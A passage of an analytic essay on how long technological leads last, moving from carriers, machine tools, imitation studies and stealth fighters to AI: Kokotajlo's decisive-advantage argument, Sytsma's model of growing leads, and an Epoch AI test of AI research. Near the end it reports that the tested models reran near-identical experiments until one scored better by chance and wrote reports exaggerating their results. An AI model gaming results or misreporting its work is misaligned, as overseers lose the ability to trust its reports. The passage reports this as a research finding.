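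Aircraft carriers are one of Horowitz's cases. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918, and British instructors helped to train Japan's naval pilots in the early 1920s. But the new Royal Air Force had taken over the British navy's aircraft in 1918, and the navy did not regain full control of them until 1939. Few senior British naval officers had made a career in flying, and the admirals mostly expected carriers to scout for Britain's battleships and slow down the enemy's. The American and Japanese navies kept their own air arms and learned to use carriers as the main striking force. In December 1941, Japan sent six carriers together to attack Pearl Harbor. By then Britain was behind both rivals in the most valuable way of using carriers, even though it had built the first one with a full-length flight deck.

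After the war, carriers became larger and more expensive, and few countries could keep up. Al Jundi's review of *The Diffusion of Military Power* notes that the Soviet Union had money and naval experts but could not build a carrier comparable to the American ones. It commissioned its first carrier for conventional fighter jets only around 1990, some 70 years after *Argus*. By then navies had long known what carriers were for. To use one well, a navy also needs pilots who can land on a moving deck, crews who can handle fuel and bombs in a confined space, escorts, supply ships, and officers with years of experience coordinating all of this.

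The Soviet case is an imperfect test of ability, because the Soviet Union was a land power with less need for carriers than the United States. It also built submarines and long-range missiles to sink American carriers, at a much lower cost than building similar carriers of its own. A leader may therefore keep its lead in a technology for decades without gaining an equally large advantage over its rivals.

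Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, considers AI more like electricity or the combustion engine than like a particular weapon. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects this general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most applications, but notes that effective military use could require considerable organisational change. In his own theory, widely available software should spread quickly, but an army that has reorganised around it could stay ahead of one that has merely bought it.

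### General-purpose technologies and national power

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a related argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues that *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use and improve, have mattered more to the rise of countries than *leading sectors*. Many other accounts focus on leading sectors, which are new industries in which the inventing country earns monopoly profits. The benefits of general-purpose technologies appear slowly and go mainly to the country that spreads them most widely, whether or not it invented them. In Ding's view, a country spreads these technologies best when it trains large numbers of ordinary engineers and connects them with researchers at the frontier.

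His main evidence against the leading-sector account comes from the period from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the world's strongest chemical industry and made most synthetic dyes. If dominance in a new, science-based industry determined economic leadership, Germany should have become the leading economy. Instead, the United States overtook Britain in productivity and stayed ahead of Germany, although much of the best science was European.

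Ding attributes this largely to machine tools, the machines that cut and shape metal parts. American manufacturers used them to make interchangeable parts, first for guns and then for sewing machines, bicycles and eventually cars. The same skills served each new industry, and American colleges were training many mechanical engineers. Germany had an advantage in chemicals, but in this period chemistry changed fewer industries than machine tools did.

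Modern patent data also show that inventors and users can be in different countries. WIPO measured how long later patents take to build on a new combination of technical knowledge. For combinations that first appear in India, Indian inventors take 11 years on average, while American inventors take three.

The spread of machine tools may not explain America's rise, because the United States also had abundant land, coal and ore, and a huge domestic market. These advantages would have raised output anyway, and they also made it worthwhile to invest in machines for mass production, so the machines' own contribution is hard to isolate. Ding's other cases have similar problems. Britain led in both inventing and spreading the technologies of the first Industrial Revolution, so that case does little to show whether inventing or spreading them mattered more. Japan led in several electronics industries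 in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States. Ding connects this with the wider American use of computers, but Japan's property and share prices also collapsed in the early 1990s, and its workforce was ageing.

Three cases are a small sample, and historians usually identify a general-purpose technology after it has changed many industries. This hindsight makes it easy to conclude that the country that spread the technology widely was bound to win.

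The most important objection for the question of leads is that Ding is explaining which country has the most productive economy over several decades, while a lead in a single industry can decide a war. Germany's chemists did not make it the richest country, but their synthetic ammonia kept it supplied with explosives during the First World War. To gain an advantage from nuclear weapons, the United States had to build a stockpile, but it did not have to persuade thousands of firms to change how they worked. Wide deployment is therefore necessary only for some kinds of advantage.

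### What slow deployment does to a lead

Slow deployment keeps the capability lead small even if the clock-time lead stays the same. Suppose two countries follow the same S-shaped adoption curve, with the follower three years behind. If the technology takes 20 years to go from 10% to 90% of its possible users, the leader is never more than 16 percentage points ahead. If it takes five years, the widest gap is 58 points.

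A follower can also overtake the leader by spreading the technology faster. WIPO reports that genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of the cotton area in the United States but only five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had streamlined its approval process. At those rates, a follower could start four years after the leader and still reach 80% a year earlier.

But slow deployment protects the leader if the follower has to deploy just as slowly. Suppose a country has spent ten years retraining its workforce and rebuilding its factories around a new machine, and a rival then obtains the complete design. The rival now has the same knowledge, but if it needs ten years to make the same changes, it is still ten years behind in use.

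Whether followers can overtake a leader that is slow to deploy depends on the cause of the delay. They can if the cause is specific to the leader, such as a restrictive law or a quarrel between departments. If everyone has to overcome the same obstacle separately, the leader keeps its advantage. The British navy's lack of control over its own aircraft was a British problem, and Japan and the United States overtook it while the problem lasted. But every navy has to spend years training its own deck crews and pilots, and the Soviet Union could not have avoided this by stealing the plans of an American carrier.

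## Imitation, leaks and late entry

The best argument for expecting small exploitation leads is that rivals can catch up by copying inventions they never thought of. This would hold even if nothing were ever invented independently more than once. Its supporters can cite measurements of how soon competitors learn of a new product, how cheaply they reproduce it and how often latecomers outsell the pioneer.

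### How fast rivals learn and copy

Using data from 100 American firms, the economist Edwin Mansfield found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. The details of how the finished product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

A rival that knows how a product works still needs time and money to bring a copy to market. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, describes another study, in which he and his colleagues collected figures on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. They counted everything a rival had to spend on a legal copy, including research, a prototype, a factory, the first marketing and any work needed to get around a patent. They measured the time from the start of the imitator's research to its first sale. On average, imitators spent 65% as much money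 as the innovator and took 70% as long.

Individual products varied widely around these averages. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that the time ratio was either below 0.4 or above 1 for about half the products, so some copies took longer than the originals. For about one product in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because rivals lacked the innovator's experience with related products. The figures are also less certain than they look, because nobody had yet copied 14 of the 48 products and the innovating firms estimated what copying those would require.

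Patents often did little to slow imitators. Rivals copied 60% of the successful patented products within four years of their launch. The firms estimated that patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, but by about 30% for prescription drugs, whose composition a chemist can often determine quickly. They thought patents had delayed the first imitator by no more than a few months for about half of the innovations, and by four years or more for about 15%.

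Together, the two studies suggest that an innovator's lead could be much shorter than the time an imitator needs to bring out its product, because the imitator can start before the launch. Suppose an innovator takes four years to get from its decision to its first sale, and an imitator needs 70% as long, or 2.8 years. If the imitator starts on the day of the launch, it will be 2.8 years behind. If it starts when it hears of the project, 15 months after the decision, it will reach the market less than three weeks after the innovator. This second case is optimistic for the imitator, because many of Mansfield's imitators presumably had a finished product to examine, and a firm that has only heard of a project does not.

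Managers nevertheless value a head start. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) surveyed research executives about what protects their firms from imitation. In semiconductors and computers, the executives rated being first and gaining experience sooner far above patents.

### What each channel carries

Rivals can copy an invention by reading what the inventor publishes, taking the product apart, hiring the inventor's staff, stealing its files, buying a licence or using the same suppliers. Each method gives them something different.

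Publication spreads principles, but readers may be unable or slow to use them. In 1962 a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, published a theory of how radar waves scatter from an object's edges, and in the 1970s engineers at the American company Lockheed used it to design an aircraft that radar could hardly see. The Soviet Union was not the first to use the theory, and every other country had the same article. Yet The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) describes the United States as still unrivalled in stealth 57 years after the theory appeared. Even readers who can use a published result take time to do so. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures this delay by how long other organisations take to cite a scientific paper. It puts the most common delay at about three years between universities and firms and 3.3 years between firms, compared with 4.8 years for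 the same firms' technology.

Taking a product apart, or *reverse engineering* it, reveals more about its design than about how to make it. In *Rockwell v Dev I*, an American lawsuit over trade secrets, Rockwell argued that nobody could work out how to make the parts of its printing presses by inspecting them. The court explained that a manufacturer also needed a drawing with the materials, dimensions, tolerances and methods, so Rockwell gave these drawings to the outside machine shops that made its parts. A shared supplier can therefore pass on manufacturing details that a competitor couldn't learn by inspection. It can also sell the same equipment to both competitors, as ASML does with its lithography machines, but each buyer still has to learn to run a factory with it.

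Engineers have skills that technical drawings leave out. Von Hippel (1988), in *The Sources of Innovation*, found that when engineers at small American steel mills lacked some know-how, they often could not find it in any publication, and the engineers most likely to have it worked for competitors. Asking them could save a lot of time and money. But one engineer knows only part of a large project. Lockheed designed its first stealth fighter, the F-117, with a team of 50 engineers, whereas more than 6,000 worked on the later F-35. A defector from the F-35 team would take a much smaller share of the design with them.

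Spies can obtain documents that no company would publish, as they did for the Soviet atomic bomb. The usefulness of those documents depends on what the recipient can already make. The Soviet Union learned from an American spy ring how the US Navy manufactured its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them. In the early 1980s it secretly bought better machines from Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, although experts disagree about how much the purchase contributed to quieter Soviet submarines.

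A licence may be the most complete channel because it can include training and help from the inventor, but the owner decides what to include. In 1974 seven large American chemical companies told Mansfield how they expected to use their research results abroad over the first five years. They expected to license about a quarter of their entirely new products and none of their entirely new processes. They planned to keep most of these processes at home and supply foreigners only with the goods. They feared that they could not tell if a foreign firm was illegally using a process, since it would be hidden inside a factory.

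### Britain's ban on exporting machines

Britain tried to keep machines and skilled people at home during the Industrial Revolution. According to the BBC's *Industrial espionage*, laws of 1774 banned textile workers from travelling to America and banned anyone from taking textile machinery or plans out of England. Parliament later extended the restrictions to the metal industries. In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) studied government records and concluded that the policy became increasingly contradictory and impossible to enforce, despite the officials' ingenuity.

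Customs officers were too few and too weak to enforce the controls on machinery exports. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blogger's summary of Jeremy's article, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance for it. In 1824 Parliament allowed skilled workers to emigrate but kept its controls on machinery, so a mechanic could legally leave and build abroad the machine that his employer could not legally ship. In an 1826 debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Exportation of Machinery*, one member complained that British machine makers had been unable to fill orders worth £20,000 while their workmen starved and the most skilful left for other countries. Parliament gave up the last controls in 1843.

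The most famous leak came through Samuel Slater, who had served an apprenticeship in a Derbyshire cotton mill that used Richard Arkwright's water-powered spinning machines. He sailed to America in 1789, carrying no plans of the machines. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, already had copies of them, but they did not work properly until Slater, who had run the originals, rebuilt them. In 1790 they began to spin cotton by water power.

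This was still 19 years after Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. It is hard to tell how much of this delay the bans caused, because the American colonies had little industry and then fought a war with Britain. The bans' failure also did not quickly end Britain's lead in use. The technology spread early to a few places that had capital, water power and customers, and much later to the rest. As the estimates of adoption lags showed, mechanical spindles took 130 years on average to reach other countries. Britain remained the largest exporter of cotton cloth until Japan overtook it in the early 1930s.

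### How soon competitors enter

Over the twentieth century, competitors became much quicker to enter markets for new products. Agarwal and Gort (2001), in *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986*, examined 46 major product innovations in the United States and measured the time from the first commercial sale to the arrival of later competitors. The average fell from almost 33 years around the beginning of the twentieth century to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986.

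This is the most striking number in favour of small leads, and it fits Mansfield's finding that rivals copied most successful patented products within four years. It covers independent inventors as well as imitators, since anyone who starts selling counts as a competitor. But for the same reason, it measures how soon a competitor enters the market, not how soon one catches up, and a competitor with only 1% of the market is enough to end the count.

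Catching up after entry can take much longer. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry* covers 34 categories of frequently purchased consumer goods. Pioneers had larger market shares than later entrants, and a longer time alone in the market increased their advantage. Second entrants took more than two decades to eliminate that advantage. If the same applied to a product whose first competitor arrived after 3.4 years, the pioneer would have the market to itself for that time and stay ahead for some 20 years more. However, the comparison includes only surviving brands, and many pioneers fail.

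### What happens to pioneers

Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, questioned the evidence for managers' long-held assumption that the first firm in a market would win. Most of that evidence came from a database of business surveys, in which pioneers had an average market share of about 29%. The surveys left out pioneers that had gone out of business, and successful firms tended to remember themselves as pioneers. Of the firms in the database, 52% said they were among the first in their markets.

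Golder and Tellis instead used accounts written at the time. They studied some 500 brands in 50 kinds of product, using 450 articles and 125 books, and identified the first seller in 36 of the 50. They compared these pioneers with *early leaders*, the firms with the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
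| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |
| Average entry after the pioneer | – | 13 years |

In the study, a firm failed if it stopped selling that kind of product under its original brand. For products that appeared after the Second World War, the early leader entered only five years after the pioneer, and the pioneer typically kept first place for five years. Chux sold disposable nappies 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold a personal computer six years before IBM. Crisco, a brand of cooking fat, was the only pioneer that clearly owed its lasting position to being first.

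The sample was not chosen to make pioneers look bad. Seven of the products had a famous pioneer, and 12 came from a list of brands that had stayed at or near the top for 60 years. The study has no data on profits, so a pioneer that failed may still have been very profitable for a few years.

The comparison with early leaders is less fair. A firm counted as an early leader only if it had already succeeded, while a pioneer only had to be first. The second column leaves out the hundreds of other firms that entered late and never led. Golder and Tellis suggest that a firm might do better to let others explore a market before entering it, but supporting that advice would require knowing how latecomers in general fared.

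The results undermine the idea that the first firm to sell a product will stay ahead, but they are weaker evidence that no firm will. More than half of the early leaders were still leading when Golder and Tellis did their study, and of 25 brands that led their markets in 1923, 19 still led in 1983. In these markets, a later entrant often took the lead and could then keep it for decades. Golder and Tellis think early leaders succeeded because they saw the opportunity and were willing to spend heavily on developing the market. If so, the pioneers failed because they lacked the complementary assets that Teece describes.

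### Weapons that have become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that advanced weapons have become harder to copy. If so, the fall from 33 years to 3.4 does not mean that everything is becoming easier to copy. They dispute what the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called the advantage of backwardness, a latecomer's ability to save time and money by using what others have already worked out.

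A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 Phantom of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code and the F-35 of 2015 on 5.6 million. Each additional part can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Engineers find these faults by building, testing and rebuilding, and much of what they learn never gets written down.

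An imitator therefore needs *absorptive capacity*, the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience required to use somebody else's knowledge. Gilli and Gilli argue that civilian industry used to provide most of this. Rolls-Royce, for example, went from making cars to making reliable aircraft engines within a year during the First World War. No car factory today works to the precision a stealth aircraft needs, since three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make the aircraft visible to radar.

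They compare two attempts at imitation. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience building warships, and its navy had ignored early reports of the new design. Germany nevertheless built comparable ships within three to five years, partly because the steelmaker Krupp could adapt what it already knew about armour and guns. When the fleets met at Jutland in 1916, 2.45% of British shells and 2.3% of German shells hit their targets.

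China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s and had extensive access to foreign technology and expertise. Hackers took some 50 terabytes of data from the Pentagon, including designs of American stealth fighters. China recruited engineers who had worked for Western companies, obtained the wreck of an F-117 shot down over Serbia in 1999, and had Russian specialists teach its workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter under licence. Its stealth fighter, the J-20, entered service in 2017, 12 years after the American F-22. Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22 in stealth, engines and probably electronics. China spent some $22 billion developing fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, but three of the four J-20s at its own air show in 2018 flew with Russian engines.

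They also argue that imitation saved little money. They cite an estimate of $100 million to $120 million for each J-20, against $143 million for an F-22, and call this a saving of 14 to 20%. But those figures imply a saving of 16 to 30%, the upper end of which is close to the 35% average that Mansfield found for ordinary products. That is still a modest discount for a less capable aircraft.

#### Objections

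The Diplomat's *Why China's Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* (2020) accepts Gilli and Gilli's explanation of why Soviet efforts to steal technology often failed, but expects China to do better. Chinese companies belong to technology supply chains around the world, and Chinese students and universities take part in research abroad, which gives China access that the Soviet Union had to struggle for. Gilli and Gilli could answer that China already had this access while it was struggling with the J-20. But suppliers and students transfer skills more slowly than hackers transfer files, so the benefits may have come later. By most outside estimates, China has since built more J-20s than the United States built F-22s, and it now equips them with Chinese engines.

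Comparing two cases a century apart also cannot separate the effect of complexity from that of everything else that had changed. Germany was one of the world's leading industrial economies in 1906, while in the 1990s China's experience of building fighters was mostly with Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. Any country starting that far behind might need 20 years. Japan is a better test, because by the 1980s it was a leader in high technology and had worked with American arms makers for decades. Its F-2 fighter, adapted from the American F-16, was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much. This supports Gilli and Gilli, though a country that builds only a small number of aircraft will pay more for each, however skilled it is.

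Their argument is less convincing for commercial products. They cite Google's struggle to match Apple's smartphones as an example of how hard imitation is even there, but Google's operating system now runs most of the world's phones. The difference may be that phone makers can buy nearly every component from a specialist, while a government that wants a stealth fighter has to make the critical ones itself. The commercial and military evidence can then be consistent. Leads should be short where a follower can buy the parts and hire the people, and long where hostile governments control both.

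### Two routes to a small lead

Followers can learn an invention by copying it or by inventing it themselves, and no single obstacle blocks both. Secrecy prevents copying but cannot stop independent invention, as public-key cryptography showed. A patent publishes the invention for anyone to study, but lets its owner stop even an independent inventor from using it. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property Protection* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2013) quotes a 1974 US Supreme Court opinion which held, partly for this reason, that trade secret law gives "far weaker protection in many respects than the patent law".

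A rough calculation shows which route matters more. Suppose that independent invention would take ten years on average, as in the earlier example of an important idea, and that a leak would take one year, about what Mansfield found. If both have a constant chance of happening at any moment and neither affects the other, a rival will have the idea after

1 / (1/10 + 1/1) ≈ 0.91 years

on average, or about 11 months. Without any independent inventors, it would take 12. In an industry that leaks this quickly, simultaneous invention shortens the leader's time alone by a month, and the many multiples in the history of science have almost nothing to do with why leads are small. If perfect secrecy stops the leaks, the average wait is the full ten years, and everything depends on whether someone else has the same idea.

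The argument from multiples therefore matters most for secret projects, such as weapons and codes, where rivals cannot look at the product. A follower is also least likely to be able to buy the necessary equipment for these projects.

A follower that steals or rediscovers the knowledge behind a technology still has to find factories, suppliers and trained workers. The United States faced this problem with its own F-22, which it stopped making in 2011. It still owned the design, but a 2017 Air Force study estimated that restarting production would cost $10 billion, a quarter of what the country had paid for all 194 of the original aircraft.

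## When a small lead grows and when it fades

A leader keeps improving its technology while a follower is catching up. Whether the gap widens or closes depends on how fast each improves, and on whether being ahead makes it easier to improve faster.

### A short lead in a fast world

In 2019, Kokotajlo accepted Paul Christiano's forecast that the transition to advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30% or more.

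Kokotajlo began by asking how long a lead would have been decisive in the past. In chess's rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent wins about 90% of the time. He guessed that, several times in the last 300 years, the strongest country would have had at least that margin over the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. So a 30-year lead might have been enough to conquer the world, if any country had managed to get one. If progress runs ten times as fast, a three-year lead is equivalent, and if it runs 100 times as fast, 0.3 years (less than four months) is enough. He thought leads of this length were already reasonably common.

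The historical comparison is shaky, and Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, would probably agree. If the German army of 1939 were sent back to 1910, it might run out of fuel before it got very far, because nobody was producing enough then. The 30-year figure also comes from comparing great powers with the rest of the world, and a company starts out much smaller than a great power.

A project also has to keep its lead long enough to use it. Kokotajlo imagined several projects that each make discoveries and either publish them for everyone to use or keep them private. The leader can stay ahead without inventing faster than the rest of the world combined, because it has its own secrets as well as everything the others have published. He did not expect leaks and spying to become 10 to 100 times faster along with research, since people and institutions would change much less than technology.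 AI companies could also run on investors' money for years without selling their best ideas. Britain had failed to keep its textile machines secret, but he thought one company could keep secrets much more easily than a whole economy could.

In his scenario, the leading project's lead shrinks from a year to six months. He mistakenly equated those six months with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, they are worth 5 to 50 years. By his own 30-year standard, a six-month lead would be decisive only if progress ran at least 60 times as fast.

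### Counting ideas and counting years

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, which he published in January 2021, he explained that he had confused a lead in private ideas with a lead in time. The two are related roughly as follows:

clock-time lead = ideas the leader has and the follower lacks ÷ ideas the follower gains per year

A leader with 100 private ideas is ten years ahead of a follower who gains 10 ideas a year. If everyone speeds up tenfold, the same 100 ideas give the leader a one-year lead.

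If all projects keep all their ideas private, the leader's clock-time lead stays the same. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway, one after the other. Suppose they start three seconds apart and each gains two metres per second every second. One second after the second car sets off, it is 15 metres behind. Six seconds later it is 51 metres behind, but it still passes every point on the road three seconds after the first car.

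Public research gives the leader and the follower the same ideas, and when it speeds up, the follower needs less time to close a given gap. Kokotajlo supposes that the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research and 10% from its own. Say the leader starts 100 ideas ahead of a follower that gains 10 a year, which puts the follower ten years behind. Public research then speeds up until it gives each of them 90 ideas a year, while the leader finds 10 of its own and the follower nine. After five years at that rate, the leader is 105 ideas ahead, but the follower now gains 99 a year and would reach the leader's current position in about 13 months.

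He concluded that keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up this much would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century. He no longer stood by his original argument.

A reader then asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time. "Maybe," he replied, and said he would like to see a better model built on this. A simple example supports the reader's suggestion. If domination takes 300 private ideas, it requires a 30-year lead at 10 ideas a year and a three-year lead at 100. A project with 100 private ideas has a third of what it needs at either speed, because faster progress shortens both its lead in years and the lead it requires. So acceleration alone does not make domination more likely, as Kokotajlo had first argued, but it does not make it less likely either. The likelihood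 depends on whether the leader's stock of private ideas grows.

Measuring a lead by the number of extra ideas also has a weakness, because 100 extra ideas may be worth a great deal when the rival has 100 and very little when the rival has 10,000. If a lead depends on the ratio between the two projects' totals, public research shrinks it by adding ideas to both, even when the number of private ideas stays the same. The leader would then have to keep adding private ideas to preserve its advantage.

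Kokotajlo still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely this time than in the past, because leaks would speed up less than research. He also thought one company would probably have enough of a lead if it did 30% of the relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years. Both judgements are guesses, and AI may make secrets easier to steal, in which case leaks could keep pace with research.

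### A model of three gaps

Ideas are only one thing that can make a lead grow. A country that uses AI widely earns money it can spend on more computers and gains experience it can use to improve its AI. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at RAND, models these effects mathematically in *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

The model has a leader and a follower, which are countries or groups of countries. It keeps track of three gaps between them:

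- Δx, the technology gap, is the difference in how productive a unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI does the work.
- Δz, the deployment gap, is the difference in how much AI labour each side has put to work relative to its human labour.
- Δh, the hardware gap, is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI.

All three are differences between logarithms, so they measure ratios. A gap of 0 means equality, and a gap of 0.69 means that the leader has twice as much. Each gap changes over time according to its own equation:

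yearly change in Δx = φ + λxΔx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

yearly change in Δz = ξ + ρΔx + λzΔz − τ × (the amount by which Δz exceeds Δh, if any)

yearly change in Δh = ψ + μΔy + λhΔh

Δy is the gap in income per person. If investors respond quickly and borrowing costs are the same on both sides, it equals the technology gap plus the gap in deployed AI. The table defines the other symbols and gives the range of values Sytsma tried.

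| Symbol | What it measures | Range |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | The effect of the technology gap on itself: negative if imitation closes it, positive if better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
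| β | How much the technology improves through use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a shortage of hardware holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How strongly higher income speeds up the building of hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

#### When hardware is plentiful

After the head start has faded, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and the remaining terms decide whether the lead grows. Suppose that there is hardware to spare and that λx is negative, so there is no intelligence explosion. Better technology keeps widening the deployment gap, while the deployment gap keeps closing by itself. The two effects balance when the deployment gap is ρ/|λz| times as large as the technology gap. A deployment gap of that size adds βρ/|λz| to the technology gap each year for every unit of technology gap, and imitation takes away |λx|. The lead therefore grows if

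βρ > λxλz

The right-hand side is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers. In words, a lead grows if use and technology improve each other faster than the two gaps close by themselves.

Sytsma gives two examples at opposite extremes. In the first, which he calls a development flywheel, β and ρ are both 0.9, and both gaps close quickly, with λx and λz at −0.2. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and λxλz is only 0.04. In the second, AI progress stalls, with β at 0.05, ρ at 0.1, and λx and λz both at −0.25. Here βρ is 0.005, which is less than λxλz at 0.0625, so the lead fades, eventually halving about every four years.

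The first example implies extremely fast growth. A country that starts with a 10% advantage in both technology and deployment has a 21% advantage in both after about a year, 46% after two and more than 100% after three. No country could keep this up for long, because its use of AI would soon outgrow its hardware.

#### When hardware is scarce

If hardware limits deployment, only the AI that a country can actually run improves its technology. The loop then goes through money, since better technology raises income, income pays for hardware, hardware allows more use, and use improves the technology. With fast investment, the lead grows if

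βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The sum λh + μ appears because income from existing hardware pays for some of the new hardware, so the hardware gap closes more slowly. With Sytsma's values, the two conditions give these results.

| Example | βρ | λxλz | Lead with plentiful hardware | βμ | λx(λh + μ) | Lead with scarce hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.005 | 0.0625 | Fades | 0.0005 | 0.06 | Fades |
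| Stable gap | 0.08 | 0.0225 | Grows | 0.01 | 0.015 | Fades |
| Development flywheel | 0.81 | 0.04 | Grows | 0.09 | 0.02 | Grows |

In the middle row, a shortage of hardware turns a growing lead into a fading one, but it fades so slowly that it eventually takes about 32 years to halve. In the last row, the lead still grows when hardware is scarce, though the gaps take four and a half years to double instead of one. Scarce hardware can therefore protect a follower, but not if the leader earns enough to keep buying more of it.

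If a country takes years to build up capital such as buildings and ordinary machines, its income advantage appears later. But when AI hardware is plentiful, this slow investment does not affect whether the lead grows.

### What the simulations can tell us

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with random ones, treating every value within a range as equally likely. Each run covered 20 years and began with a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the lead fades and the percentage in which the leader becomes at least 100 times as rich per person as the follower.

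| Head start | Fades, fast investment | Fades, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment | Hundredfold gap, slow investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4 | 23.6 | 45.8 | 38.8 |
| 6 months | 20.2 | 22.2 | 52.8 | 44.8 |
| 12 months | 20.6 | 20.0 | 56.6 | 45.6 |
| 24 months | 21.6 | 20.2 | 62.0 | 58.4 |

About a fifth of the runs converge, however long the head start. A longer head start mainly makes the outcome more extreme when the lead grows, because in the model the head start sets the size of the first gap and the other values determine whether it grows or shrinks. If the model is right about this, a three-month lead can be as dangerous as a two-year lead, given enough time.

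The runs that do not converge vary widely in how far the lead grows. In about 28% of all runs, the lead grows but falls short of a hundredfold gap, and in these runs the leader is on average only 30% richer after 20 years. To reach a hundredfold gap in that time, the leader's income has to grow about 26% a year faster than the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reach a hundredfold gap, 1,942 have a positive λx, meaning the technology gap is self-reinforcing. Another 80 reach it through reinvestment in hardware. Only two reach it through the feedback loop between use and technology alone, because runs that start this way usually end up short of hardware.

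#### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma's choice of range for λx guaranteed that the lead would grow in about 2,500 of the 4,000 runs, so these figures do not show a four-in-five chance that a lead in AI will grow. The range is −0.30 to 0.50, so λx is positive in 62.5% of draws. A positive λx always makes the lead grow in this model, because λxλz is then negative and βρ is never less than zero. Within the ranges used, a positive λx also meets the second condition.

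Roughly 56% of the remaining 1,500 or so runs converge. Only about 5% reach a hundredfold gap, compared with about 78% of the runs in which λx is positive. Someone who is sure that AI will not produce an intelligence explosion should therefore expect results quite different from the headline ones.

Even among these runs, the ranges favour growth when hardware is plentiful. λxλz is at most 0.108, and the product of β and ρ, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, is larger than that about 65% of the time. Sytsma chose this range for β and ρ because there was no historical evidence to narrow it down. This is a reasonable way to explore a model, but it gives high and low values equal weight without evidence for either.

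The upper limit for λx is also largely guesswork. Sytsma took an estimate that automated research would make AI software improve about four times as fast. He assumed that half of this improvement matters for the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader, which gave him 0.53. But 0.53 is the rate at which the leader pulls away, whereas λx multiplies the existing gap. The two are the same only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

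Other simplifications probably make the model's leads last too long. Diffusion works at the same proportional rate whatever the size of the gap, although a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if large gaps attracted more imitation, the lead would tend to settle at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever. The model also assumes that AI can completely replace human labour and that its owners can deploy it without losing control.

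The two conditions still show that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, and they identify what one would have to measure to find out whether it will. In the simulations, λx matters more than anything else, at least over the ranges Sytsma chose, so the next step is to see whether there is evidence that it is positive.

### Does AI speed up AI research?

In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), which tested whether AI can invent new methods for training AI. The group chose a technique that human researchers had recently invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the technique, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent something comparable. Each model had 3,000 hours on specialised chips and no internet access.

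Neither model came close to matching the human technique. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the technique's gain, but it made training much slower, and adjusting for this cut the figure to 15%. The method also seemed to be based on earlier ones. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that exaggerated what they had done.

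Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably had the human technique in their training data but still could not match it. This suggests that they had difficulty carrying out research ideas as well as thinking of them. Owen and Bye concluded that AI was far from automating AI research, although recent models scored far better than models from a year earlier would have.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which AI agents had six days to work on the central question of an unpublished paper, and that paper's human authors judged the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both pieces of work.

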